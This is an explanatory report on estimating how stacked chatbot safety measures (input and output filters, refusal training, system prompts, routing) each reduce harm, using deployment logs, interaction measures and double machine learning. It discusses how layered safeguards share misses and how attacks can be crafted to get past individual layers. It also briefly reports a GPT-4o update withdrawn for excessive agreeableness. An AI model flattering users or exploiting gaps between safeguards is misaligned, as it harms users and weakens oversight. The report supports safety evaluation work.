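# Estimating the separate and joint effects of stacked AI safety mitigations from deployment logs with double machine learning

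## The question and the ideas needed to ask it

AI companies protect a deployed chatbot with several safety measures at once, together called the mitigation stack. They train the model to refuse certain requests, give it standing instructions, and filter what users send and what the model answers. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this strategy defence in depth, because if one safeguard fails, another may still hold. A company usually sees a single number for the whole stack, the harm rate, which is the share of conversations in which a defined harmful output reaches the user. Estimating how much each measure contributes to the harm rate, and how the measures act in combination, is a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with what an action changes. Double machine learning is a family of causal inference estimators suited to non-randomised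 data, such as the logs companies keep of ordinary use.

### The October 2025 ChatGPT figures

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI announced that undesired responses in sensitive conversations had fallen by 65 to 80 percent. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company had retrained ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, expanded access to crisis hotlines, begun re-routing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take a break during long sessions.

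The headline range covers three estimates of how far undesired responses fell in production traffic (real use, as opposed to tests). An undesired response is any reply that does not fully comply with OpenAI's own guidelines, a broader category than a harmful one. OpenAI reports a 65 percent fall for conversations with signs of psychosis, mania or similar symptoms and about 80 percent for emotional reliance on the chatbot, and it credits the model update for both. For self-harm and suicide it reports a 65 percent fall but credits "additional safeguards and the improved model" together. All the figures are relative to the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. OpenAI published no underlying production rates, so a 65 percent fall could mean a drop from 10 percent of responses to 3.5 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent.

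The rollout dates help a little in working out which change caused the difference. Break reminders began on 4 August, according to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), eleven days before the baseline model came out, so they were probably present on both sides of the comparison. Routing came later. On 2 September, OpenAI promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would "soon" send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model. By late September it was testing routing on individual messages, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025).

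OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 3 October then announce two changes made on the same day. The default model, GPT-5 Instant, was updated, and distress messages that had been going to reasoning models would now go to the updated model. From that day, the value of routing depended on the model update, because the router sent people to the updated model. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

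Tests outside production offer a partial check. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October models on deliberately difficult prompts. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3 to 92.6 percent on mental health, from 50.7 to 97.6 percent on emotional reliance, and from 87.4 to 93.3 percent on prompts about self-harm intent. Failures therefore fell by roughly 90, 95 and 47 percent. The first two results make it very plausible that the new model caused much of the improvement in production. The self-harm result is harder to interpret. The 47 percent fall is smaller than the 65 percent fall in production, as one would expect if routing and hotlines had also helped. But failures fell by about 61 percent on another OpenAI test set, of more than 1,000 difficult self-harm conversations, so the choice of prompts could account for most of the gap. OpenAI warns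 that error rates on these tests do not represent average production traffic.

Testing each change alone would not be enough either. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become excessively agreeable. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI judged that together they may have caused the problem.

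Companies still release safety measures in bundles. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces short safety notes carried over from earlier conversations, along with new training in how to use them. It reports that in internal evaluations, the package improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39 percent on the then-default model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, combines training, standing instructions and a classifier (a small AI model that sorts text into categories) that brings up a helpline banner. Anthropic runs its suicide and self-harm evaluations without the standing instructions to get a clearer view of the model's own tendencies. This is a sensible way to study the model, but it doesn't show how much the instructions and the banner add for real users.

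### The stack and the log it leaves behind

A message typically meets the measures in this order:

1. Account checks determine which version of the service a user gets. Under the plan in OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), a user whose age the company cannot estimate with confidence gets the under-18 version by default.
2. An input filter examines the request before the main model answers. On Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, automated checks run on every request and also cover files, search results and stored memory. Many blocked requests go to a less capable model instead.
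3. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions, tells the model how to handle sensitive subjects.
4. The model itself, after refusal training, may decline all or part of the request.
5. An output filter checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off midway.

Real stacks are less orderly than this, because one measure can switch on part of another. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a classifier that triggers extra instructions in the system prompt when it detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware. Other measures act after the conversation. OpenAI lists offline detection and disruption of threats alongside trained refusals and classifiers. A warning or a ban at that stage changes which users come back the following week.

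A measure is enabled when the company has switched it on for a conversation, and it fires when it blocks, refuses or changes something. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its new safeguards were enabled for every user and fired in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. An analyst who compared those sessions with the rest would mostly be comparing suspicious requests with innocent ones. Estimating a filter's effect requires comparing conversations where it is enabled with conversations where it is not.

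The raw material for that comparison is a log with one row per conversation. A usable row would look something like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Text | The user's messages and the model's answers |
| Time | 3 October, 14:07 |
| User | Account code, country, age of account, earlier flags |
| Product | Consumer app |
| Model version | October release |
| Measures enabled | Input filter on, system prompt B, output filter off |
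| Measures fired | Model refused; input filter silent |
| Harm label | 0 (no harmful output reached the user) |

Commercial systems already record much of this. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes a record that contains the model's name, a timestamp, the answer, and separate severity grades for the prompt and the answer on hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Some filters also report "detected" and "filtered" as separate fields. In what Microsoft calls annotate mode, such a filter flags content without blocking it. This lets a company run a filter on live traffic and see what it would have blocked, which engineers call a shadow deployment.

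However, Microsoft's sample record has no user field, and its only information about harm is the filters' results, so it leaves out any harm the filters missed. A company needs a separate harm label from human reviewers or another model, and it may have little time to produce one. Anthropic, for example, keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, for safety purposes only, and then deletes almost all of it.

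### Potential outcomes, confounders and overlap

A log records what happened under the safety measures in force, but the company wants to know what would have happened under others. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, argue that many decisions about language models raise the same kind of question, from choosing training data to choosing which model answers a query. They write X for the recorded context, A for the choice the system made, and Y for the result. In a safety stack, X is the text, the user and the time. A is the combination of measures that were on, and Y is 1 if a harmful output reached the user and 0 otherwise.

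Y(a) is then the potential outcome, which is what would have happened in a conversation under combination a, whether or not the company used it. Suppose a user asks for a convincing phishing email. With the output filter on, the user gets nothing, so Y(on) = 0. With it off, the user gets a working email, so Y(off) = 1. The filter's effect in this conversation is the difference between the two values, but the conversation took place only once, so the log contains only one of them. Analysts therefore estimate averages instead. E[Y(on)] is the harm rate if every conversation had run with the filter, and E[Y(off)] is the harm rate if none had.

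The obvious shortcut is to compare conversations that had the filter with conversations that did not. It fails when there is a confounder, something that affects both which measures a conversation gets and how likely harm is. Suspicion about a user is a natural candidate. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company has trained the model to apply a more conservative refusal boundary to users flagged as potentially high risk. Suppose a company treats a filter the same way and enables it mostly for flagged accounts:

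| Accounts | Filter | Conversations | Harmful | Harm rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | On | 9,000 | 9 | 0.10% |
| Ordinary | Off | 81,000 | 162 | 0.20% |
| Flagged | On | 9,000 | 180 | 2.00% |
| Flagged | Off | 1,000 | 40 | 4.00% |
| All | On | 18,000 | 189 | 1.05% |
| All | Off | 82,000 | 202 | 0.25% |

The filter halves the harm rate within each kind of account, although the totals in the bottom two rows make it appear to quadruple harm. The totals mislead because half of the filtered conversations come from flagged accounts, compared with about one in eighty of the unfiltered ones. Ordinary accounts produce 90 percent of all conversations, so the overall harm rate would be 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 2.00 = 0.29 percent with the filter on everywhere and 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 4.00 = 0.58 percent with it off everywhere. The filter therefore lowers the harm rate by 0.29 percentage points,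 provided that account type is the only confounder.

Frauen and colleagues give the same warning about routers. If a system sends harder questions to a larger model, a plain comparison of logged results can make the larger model look worse than it is.

A conversation's propensity is the probability that it gets a particular combination, given its recorded features. In the table, the propensity of having the filter on is 10 percent for ordinary accounts and 90 percent for flagged ones. The calculation depends on both kinds of account appearing with and without the filter. This condition is called overlap, and it requires every kind of conversation to have a real chance of getting every combination being compared. If the company had filtered all flagged accounts, the row with 1,000 conversations would be empty, and the 4 percent would be a guess.

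Overlap fails easily in practice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with cybersecurity safeguards lifted for a small group of vetted defenders. Ordinary users had no chance of getting Mythos 5, so the logs contain no ordinary users without those safeguards. ChatGPT's rollout in autumn 2025 left a similar gap. Four on/off measures allow sixteen combinations, but OpenAI's announced schedule included only a few and never paired the updated model with the earlier routing rule.

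In a randomised trial, the company sets the propensity itself. It could flip a coin for each account, enable the filter on heads, and compare the two groups directly. Flagged accounts would then generate about 10 percent of the conversations in each group. Any other kind of risky user, including kinds nobody had thought to flag, would also generate the same share of conversations in both groups on average. In an observational study, the analyst takes the assignments the company has already made and tries to correct for the reasons behind them.

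### Why companies turn to logs

Companies already run some trials. OpenAI, for example, tests promising models on a small number of users before launch, using measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage patterns. Trials of safety measures can be harder to justify. OpenAI estimates that around 0.15 percent of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. A trial of hotline links would have to withhold the links from some of these users, which is very hard to defend if the company already believes the links help. This objection is weaker when it is unclear whether a measure helps.

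It is also too late to repeat the October 2025 launch with the new model but without the new routing rule, and OpenAI retired GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT in February 2026. If a launch had no control group, its logs are the only production evidence there will ever be.

That evidence can answer the question only if the effect is what statisticians call identifiable, meaning that the data and the analyst's openly stated assumptions allow only one value for it. If the effect is not identifiable, more data does not help. Frauen and colleagues give the example of an automated judge that favours long answers, with no human labels to check it against. Adding more judged examples only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. They list several reasons for caution about logs, including that past policy determined each choice and that some outcomes are never labelled. Their paper is a research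 agenda, and its deployment examples concern routing, retrieval and prompt design, not stacks of safeguards. They also leave open whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to remove confounding in routing. The same doubt applies to safety measures, and no published study has yet completed the whole analysis for a stack.

Double machine learning is used for the observational case. The analyst trains one model to predict harm from everything recorded about a conversation, and another to predict which measures the conversation got. Statisticians call these predictions nuisance functions because the analyst needs them only as intermediate steps. The method then compares what the predictions leave unexplained, to see whether conversations that got the filter more often than their features suggested also had less harm than their features suggested. A built-in correction keeps modest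 errors in either prediction from distorting the result much. This would be a laborious way to reach the 0.29 points above, where there are only two kinds of account. But real logs have thousands of features, most of them contained in text, and Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, point out that the method can take text and images as inputs. It can adjust only for what the log contains, though. If the company had flagged accounts because of an unrecorded tip, the error in the bottom two rows of the table would remain, however many conversations the analyst added.

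## What counts as a separate effect and as an interaction

In the flagged-accounts example, the company had one filter, whose effect was 0.29 percentage points. With a second measure in the stack, the filter has at least two effects, one when the other measure is off and one when it is on. Both are valid, and which one an analyst should report depends on what the company is deciding.

Suppose a company has a filter and refusal training. These invented harm rates describe the same traffic under each of the four combinations:

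| Filter | Refusal training | Harms per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---:|
| Off | Off | 100 |
| On | Off | 40 |
| Off | On | 30 |
| On | On | 20 |

Each figure is an average potential outcome, so confounding is not yet an issue. The next section covers how to estimate such figures from logs.

### Sixty harms or ten

Without training, the filter cuts harms from 100 to 40, preventing 60. With training, it cuts them from 30 to 20, preventing 10. Training prevents 70 harms without the filter and 20 with it. Together they prevent 80. *Causal inference from treatment-control studies having an additional factor* (2022) uses the term conditional effect for figures like the 60 and the 10, where one factor changes and the other stays fixed.

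A company launching with no protection and time to build only one measure should compare 60 with 70 and start with training. A company that already runs both and wonders whether the filter is worth its running costs needs the removal effect, which is the change in the harm rate if it switched the filter off and left training on. That effect is 10, and the harm rate would rise by the same amount during a filter outage. Tests of a filter by itself are a poor guide to the removal effect. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that a safety check's accuracy on its own did not predict what it added to a stack.

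Summarizing the filter's effect in one number requires averaging the 60 and the 10, and the average depends on how much traffic has training on. If that share is w, the average effect is 60 − 50w, which is 35 when half the traffic has training and 15 when nine-tenths does. Two companies with identical measures could honestly report 35 and 15, so a single figure for the filter's effect means little without its weights. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) makes these weights an explicit part of the definition of a factor's main effect.

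### Dividing the credit

None of these effects adds up to the total. The solo effects sum to 130 and the removal effects to 30, while the stack prevents 80. If a company wants shares that do sum to 80, perhaps to divide a budget between two teams, it can use the Shapley value, a rule from the theory of cooperative games. The rule considers every order in which the company could have added the measures, credits each measure with the reduction it brought when it joined, and averages over the orders:

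| Order | Credit to filter | Credit to training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Filter first | 60 | 20 |
| Training first | 10 | 70 |
| Average | 35 | 45 |

The split is fair in the sense that neither team gains from having been first, but it doesn't predict what happens when the filter is switched on or off for all traffic. That changes the harm rate by either 60 or 10 harms per 100,000 conversations, depending on training. A manager who removed the filter expecting a change of 35 would be off by 25 in either case.

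*Balancing Weights for Causal Inference in Observational Factorial Studies* (Yu and Ding, 2024) defines main effects that weight all settings of the other factors equally. The Shapley credits do the same when there are two measures, so they match these main effects, but they no longer match when there are three, as an example below shows.

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Attributing Effects to Interactions*, instead list the interaction as a separate term. For the filter and training, the total would be written as 60 + 70 − 50 = 80. This keeps the overlap visible, but it makes the interaction's share of the total an awkward −50/80, or about −63 percent.

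### Additive and ratio interaction

The 50 in that account is the additive interaction, the amount by which the joint effect differs from the sum of the two solo effects. VanderWeele and Knol, in *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), write it in terms of the four rates, as both − first only − second only + neither. Here that is

20 − 40 − 30 + 100 = +50.

If the effects had added, the stack would have left 100 − 60 − 70 = −30 harms, which is impossible. Two measures that each prevent more than half of the harms must overlap, because a company can prevent a given harm only once.

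The sign of the interaction is confusing because a positive interaction in harms means the measures together prevent less than the sum of their solo effects. When both factors are protective, Nova, Fazia and Bernardinelli (2024), in *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors*, recommend counting harms prevented, which turns the +50 into −50. This report counts harms throughout.

Other pairs may strengthen each other's effects. In Nova and colleagues' reanalysis of trials of statins and blood-pressure drugs, the two treatments together prevented about 4 more cardiovascular events per 1,000 people than their separate effects would suggest. Even with 27,020 participants, the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no interaction. Safety measures could also interact this way when one depends on the other. OpenAI's safety notes from earlier conversations came with training in how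 to use them, and the notes might do little for a model without that training.

On the ratio scale, the filter alone leaves 40 percent of harms and training alone leaves 30 percent. If each had the same proportional effect with the other present, the stack would leave 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 percent, or 12 harms. It actually leaves 20, so the ratio interaction is 20/12, or about 1.67. A value of 1 would mean that the proportions multiply.

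This is the number to check before forecasting a stack's performance from separate tests. The usual argument for layering relies on multiplying failure rates. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates that ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail once in ten billion cases, if their failures are independent. Even with only two layers, the forecast in the example is wrong by two-thirds.

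The two scales can also point in opposite directions. VanderWeele and Knol use data on lung cancer:

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---:|---:|
| Non-smoker | 0.11% | 0.67% |
| Smoker | 0.95% | 4.50% |

The joint effect on risk exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 2.99 percentage points, yet the joint risk ratio is only 0.78 times the product of the separate risk ratios. If two exposures both affect an outcome, they must interact on the additive scale, the ratio scale, or both. Reporting that two safety measures "interact" without naming the scale therefore adds little to reporting that both have an effect.

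VanderWeele and Knol favour the additive scale for decisions about limited resources. In one of their examples, 100 doses of a drug would cure three extra people in one group and five in another, even though the relative improvement is larger in the first group. A company faces the same choice if it can filter only some of its traffic. Suppose it serves an older model without the refusal training and a newer one with it. Filtering 100,000 conversations prevents 60 harms on the older model and 10 on the newer one. The difference between those figures is the additive interaction.

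The additive interaction grows with the number of harmful requests. If the requests doubled and nothing else changed, all four rates would double and the interaction would rise to +100, while the ratio would stay at 1.67. VanderWeele and Knol suggest reporting both scales, which seems sensible for a chatbot whose traffic changes from month to month.

### Interaction as shared misses

It helps to follow the 100 conversations that would end in harm with no measures on. Assume for now that the filter and the trained model each judge the same request, that harm gets through only if both miss it, and that neither measure ever causes harm. The four rates then fix how the 100 divide:

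| | Training stops it | Training misses it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Filter stops it | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Filter misses it | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Removing the filter would allow the 10 harms that only it stops, and removing training would allow the 20 that only training stops. Either measure alone would stop another 50 harms, which account for the additive interaction of +50.

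Most of this overlap would occur even if the layers were independent, so overlap alone is not a sign of a shared weakness. Two independent layers with the same solo results would both stop 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 of the 100, giving an interaction of +42. Only the remaining 8 reflect a tendency to miss the same requests, and they account for the difference between the 12 harms that multiplication predicts and the 20 that occur.

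Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, state the general relation. If two layers have miss rates p₁ and p₂ on the same inputs, then

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the prediction under independence. In the second, ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two layers' misses: zero if a miss by one layer carries no information about the other, and positive if they tend to miss the same inputs. With miss rates of 0.4 and 0.3 and a joint rate of 0.2,

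0.20 = 0.12 + ρ × 0.2245, so ρ ≈ 0.36.

This correlation can reach 1 only if the two miss rates are equal. The joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two, here 0.3, so ρ is at most about 0.80. A value of 0.36 is therefore nearly halfway to the worst case.

The limits matter for anyone who has tested each layer only by itself. Suppose the filter alone misses 40 percent of harms and training alone misses 30 percent. Together they could leave no harms, if they miss entirely different requests, or 30 of every 100, if the filter stops nothing that training lets through. The filter's removal effect could therefore be anything from 30 to 0. More solo testing would not narrow that range, because it doesn't show how much the two layers' misses overlap.

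Correlated misses reduce the value of a second layer but don't eliminate it. Training misses 30 percent of all harmful requests and 50 percent of those that got past the filter (20 of 40), so it still halves the harms that the filter lets through. Medical testing has the same pattern. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* notes that when two tests agree more often than they would by chance, the second is less sensitive among people who tested negative on the first.

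Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, describe a case where repeating a stool test for bowel cancer in patients with symptoms found no additional cancers. The first test found nine of the ten cancers, and the repeat missed the same patient as the first. If the tests' errors had been independent, the pair would have been expected to find 99 percent of cancers, but ten cancers are too few to settle how well the tests work together. The repeat also produced 48 extra false alarms among 1,299 patients without cancer. A second filter may similarly block harmless requests, which harm rates don't measure, so a company should calculate the filter's removal effect on those as well.

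Layers can share misses even when separate teams build them by different methods. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, trace the problem to inputs that are hard for everyone. Suppose that 50 of the 100 harmful requests are plain and 50 are disguised:

| | Requests | Filter misses | Training misses | Both miss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 50 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
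| Disguised | 50 | 40 | 25 | 20 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

Among disguised requests, the filter misses 80 percent, training misses 50 percent, and 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent get past both, as independence predicts. The two layers' misses are also independent among plain requests. Across all requests, however, ρ is 0.36, because a request the filter misses is more likely to be disguised, and training misses disguised requests more often. A month with a different share of disguised requests would have a different ρ, even if neither layer changed.

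Littlewood and colleagues show how large the resulting error can be. In their small example, each of two programs fails on 0.58 percent of inputs on average. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.003 percent for both failing, but the true figure is 0.37 percent, more than a hundred times higher. They also describe a 1980s experiment that ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, groups of three that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions.

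In principle, the correlation can be negative if requests that are hard for one layer are easy for the other. A company could aim for this by pairing layers that work in very different ways. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in advance and concluded that engineers have to measure the dependence. Later sections report measurements of it in real safeguards.

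### Layers that run in sequence

The formula for joint misses is exact only when both layers receive the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a deployed stack runs its layers in sequence, so a layer that rewrites the prompt or adds a prefix changes the next layer's input. If the filter deletes suspicious passages instead of blocking the whole message, the trained model receives a cleaner request. It may refuse less often because the deleted passages contained warning signs, or more often because they disguised the request. The joint miss rate could therefore be higher or lower than the formula predicts.

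Users also change the input. If the filter blocks a user's first message, the user may rephrase it, so the model receives a message that the user would not have written with the filter off.

The additive interaction remains valid despite these complications, because it is calculated from only the four harm rates, and each rate includes whatever the layers and users did under that combination. *Semiparametric discovery and estimation of interaction in mixed exposures using stochastic interventions* (McCoy, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) defines interaction this way, comparing expected outcomes under joint and separate interventions without assuming a form for the relationship between them. But the division into 50, 10, 20 and 20 becomes an approximation, and so does ρ.

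A related mistake is to take the two miss rates from different inputs. A tester may write one set of attacks to beat the filter and another to beat the trained model, then count the harmful tasks for which both kinds of attack succeed. That count shows which tasks are vulnerable, but not whether any single message would get past both layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat these as two separate quantities. They treat an attacker's success against the assembled stack as a third quantity, which neither of them can replace.

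### Blocked messages and selected conversations

Companies often have a count of how many times a measure fired, but this count can differ from the harm the measure prevented because it depends on the order in which the measures run. Suppose both measures are enabled and the filter runs before the model. The filter fires on 60 of the 100 harmful requests, but its removal effect is only 10, because the trained model would have refused the other 50. If the company moves the same filter behind the model, only the 30 requests that training missed reach it, and it fires on 10. The move lowers the filter's count from 60 to 10 and raises training's count from 20 to 70, while the harm rate stays at 20.

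Counts also rise and fall with the attacks. Meta's *Content actioned*, which explains the company's count of posts it has acted on, gives the example of spammers who share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. Removing those posts would cause an enormous spike in the count. The spike would mostly reflect that the spammers chose an easily detected attack, and it would not show how many people had seen the posts.

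Dividing the count by the number of conversations that reached the filter seems like an improvement, but it introduces a selection problem. Keep the filter behind the model and compare its record before and after the company adds refusal training:

| | Harmful requests reaching the filter | Disguised share | Missed by the filter | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training off | 100 | 50% | 40 | 40% |
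| Training on | 30 | 83% | 20 | 67% |

The filter appears to have become much worse, although nobody has changed it, because training has removed most of the plain requests and left the disguised ones. Fanshawe and colleagues report the same problem in medicine, where estimates of a test's accuracy are generally biased if they ignore that earlier results determined who took the test.

The remedy is again to compare conversations by which measures were enabled, and to include those that an earlier layer stopped, counting them as zero harm. With training on, there are 30 harms per 100,000 with the filter off and 20 with it on, so the removal effect is 10.

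The company can check this by running the filter in shadow mode with training left on. It should see 30 harms, 10 of them flagged by the filter, and can then predict 20 harms with the filter active. This prediction assumes that users give up when the filter blocks their messages, which a shadow deployment cannot test because it blocks nobody.

### More than two measures

Each additional measure doubles the number of combinations, so K measures have 2^K combinations, which is 32 for five measures and 1,024 for ten. Dasgupta (2012), in *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, counts 2^K − 1 separate effects. For five measures, these 31 effects are 5 main effects, 10 interactions between two measures, 10 among three, 5 among four, and 1 among all five.

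A company that only wants removal effects needs data on the full stack and on the full stack with each measure missing in turn. For five measures, that is 6 combinations instead of 32. But removal effects alone can mislead. If the company adds an exact copy of its filter, the full stack still leaves 20 harms, because the copy stops nothing that the original misses. Removing either filter then changes nothing, so both removal effects are zero. An analyst who concluded that both filters could be dropped would raise harms from 20 to 30.

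The copy also disturbs the division of credit:

| | Removal effect | Shapley credit | Equal-weight main effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Filter | 0 | 21.7 | 17.5 |
| Copy of filter | 0 | 21.7 | 17.5 |
| Training | 20 | 36.7 | 32.5 |
| Sum | 20 | 80 | 67.5 |

The Shapley credits still sum to 80, but the two filters together now receive 43.3 instead of 35, and training's credit drops from 45 to 36.7. The filter team gains credit even though the second filter adds no protection. A company therefore has to decide what counts as one measure before it uses the Shapley value to set budgets.

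With many measures, some combinations will be rare or missing from the logs. The usual response, according to Yu and Ding, is to estimate main effects and pairwise interactions and assume that higher-order interactions are negligible. They advise checking that assumption against knowledge of the field. The assumption fails badly when safeguards are duplicated. An analyst who assumed no three-way interaction and used the seven combinations other than the full stack would predict that the filter, its copy and training together leave 70 harms, when the true figure is 20.

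## How double machine learning estimates the effects

In the filter-and-training example, the four harm rates were given. With a real log, the company has to estimate each rate from the conversations that happened to get that combination of mitigations. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) combines two older ideas into a general method for such problems, called double machine learning. The ideas are the Neyman-orthogonal score, an estimating formula that small modelling errors barely affect, and cross-fitting, a way of splitting the data.

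### Why a good harm predictor is not enough

A simpler approach, regression adjustment, is to train one model to predict harm from a conversation's features and its combination of measures. The analyst uses the model to predict harm for every conversation twice, once with the filter on and once with it off, and subtracts one average from the other. This approach has two problems when the model is fitted with machine learning.

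First, flexible models regularise, meaning they pull predictions towards simpler patterns to avoid fitting noise. This usually improves predictions overall but biases some of them. In the flagged-accounts example, only 1,000 of the 100,000 conversations came from flagged accounts with the filter off, and 4 percent of those were harmful. Suppose a model predicts 3 percent for this group instead and gets everything else right. The predicted harm rate without the filter is then 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 3.00 = 0.48 percent instead of 0.58, and the filter's estimated effect drops from 0.29 percentage points to 0.19. The model could still predict very well overall, because it is wrong about only 1 percent of the log.

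More data reduces this bias, but more slowly than it reduces the standard error. With 100 times as many conversations, the standard error of an average falls by a factor of 10. A flexible model's prediction error might shrink in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of conversations, and so fall by a factor of only about 3. The bias therefore grows relative to the standard error, and the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. In a simulation by Chernozhukov and colleagues, estimates that relied on a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) were badly off, even though the function to be learned was smooth and involved few variables, which should have suited the forest.

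Second, a flexible model partly memorises the outcomes it trained on. If the analyst uses the same conversations to train the model and to estimate the effect, the model's errors are related to the noise in those conversations, and this does not average out. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that even slight memorising can cause serious bias. Their artificial predictor is perfect except that it moves each prediction a fraction 1/N^(1/2 − ε) of the way towards the observed outcome, where N is the sample size and ε is a small positive number. With a million rows and ε = 0.1, that fraction is 1/251. The predictor is still very accurate, but the bias it causes grows without limit relative to the standard error as the data increases.

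### Correcting the predictions

The standard remedy for the first problem is augmented inverse-propensity weighting, or AIPW. It starts from the predicted harm and adds a correction based on the conversations that actually got the combination in question. Write m(X) for the predicted harm under combination a, given the recorded features X, and e(X) for the propensity of getting a. Each conversation's score for combination a is

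score(a) = m(X) + (Y − m(X)) / e(X) if the conversation got a,

score(a) = m(X) if it got any other combination.

The average score over the whole log estimates E[Y(*a*)], the harm rate if every conversation had run under *a*. Dividing by the propensity weights the conversations that ran under *a* so that they also represent similar ones that did not. For example, if one in ten similar conversations ran under *a*, each of those counts as ten.

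In the flagged-accounts example, the model predicted a harm rate of 3 percent for flagged accounts without the filter, but the actual rate was 4 percent, an average error of 1 percentage point. These conversations made up 1 percent of the log, and their propensity of having the filter off was 0.10, so the correction is 0.01 × 1 / 0.10 = 0.10 percentage points. Adding this to the biased estimate of 0.48 percent gives the correct value of 0.58 percent.

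Single conversations can have surprising scores. Here are the scores for a conversation with a predicted harm of 0.002 under combination a:

| | Propensity 0.25 | Propensity 0.01 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Got a, harm occurred | 3.994 | 99.802 |
| Got a, no harm | −0.006 | −0.198 |
| Got another combination | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The score in the first cell is 0.002 + 0.998/0.25 = 3.994. Individual scores can fall outside the range 0 to 1 because they are not probabilities. If the prediction and propensity are right, the scores average to 0.002 in either column.

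The right-hand column shows why thin overlap is a problem. In a log of 100,000 conversations, one harmful conversation with a propensity of 0.25 adds about 4 harms per 100,000 to the estimated harm rate. With a propensity of 0.01, it adds about 100, five times the full stack's harm rate of 20 in the filter-and-training example. The estimate would then depend mostly on whether the log happened to include one or two such conversations. This problem gets worse when harm is rare.

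For two measures, the analyst computes four scores for each conversation. Let the first digit show whether the filter is on and the second whether training is on. The additive interaction is the average of

score(11) − score(10) − score(01) + score(00),

and the filter's removal effect is the average of score(01) − score(11). Take a risky conversation with predicted harm of 0.010 with neither measure, 0.004 with the filter alone, 0.003 with training alone and 0.002 with both. It got both, with a propensity of 0.25, and ended in harm. Its contribution to the interaction is 3.994 − 0.004 − 0.003 + 0.010 = 3.997. The other three scores are plain predictions, because the conversation has nothing to show about combinations it did not get.

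### How the errors cancel

AIPW fully corrected the estimate in the example because the propensity was exactly right. In practice, the analyst estimates both the propensity and the outcome model and gets both somewhat wrong, so some error remains. Its size can be derived in a few lines.

Consider conversations with the same features X. Their true harm rate under a is m and their true propensity is e, while the analyst's estimates are m̂ and ê. A share e of them got combination a, with an average outcome of m, so their average score is

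m̂ + e(m − m̂)/ê.

Subtracting the true value m leaves

(m̂ − m) − (m̂ − m)e/ê = (m̂ − m)(ê − e)/ê.

The bias of the whole estimate is the average, over the log, of each entry's outcome error times its propensity error, divided by its estimated propensity.

A product of two small errors is much smaller than either one. Suppose the analyst's prediction for flagged accounts without the filter is 10 percent too low, at 3.6 percent instead of 4 percent, and the estimated propensity is 10 percent too high, at 0.11 instead of 0.10. The average score is 3.6 + 0.10 × 0.4/0.11 = 3.964 percent, which is off by about 1 percent. Regression adjustment would be off by 10 percent. Inverse-propensity weighting, an older method that divides observed harms by the propensity and uses no harm predictor, would be off by about 9 percent.

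This property is called Neyman orthogonality. To define it, the analyst moves the nuisance functions (the harm rate and the propensity) a fraction λ of the way from their true values towards some wrong pair. Orthogonality requires the derivative of the expected score with respect to λ to be zero at λ = 0, whichever wrong pair the analyst chose. The AIPW bias is a product of two errors, each scaled by λ, so it is proportional to λ² and its derivative at zero is zero. The regression adjustment bias is λ times the outcome error, so its derivative is generally not zero.

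The bias in the formula is also zero if either estimate is exactly right, which is called double robustness. In a randomised trial, the propensity is exactly right, so even a poor harm predictor does not bias the result. The protection is weakest where the estimated propensity is small. If ê is 0.01 and the true value is 0.03, then (ê − e)/ê = −2, and the correction doubles the outcome error and reverses its sign.

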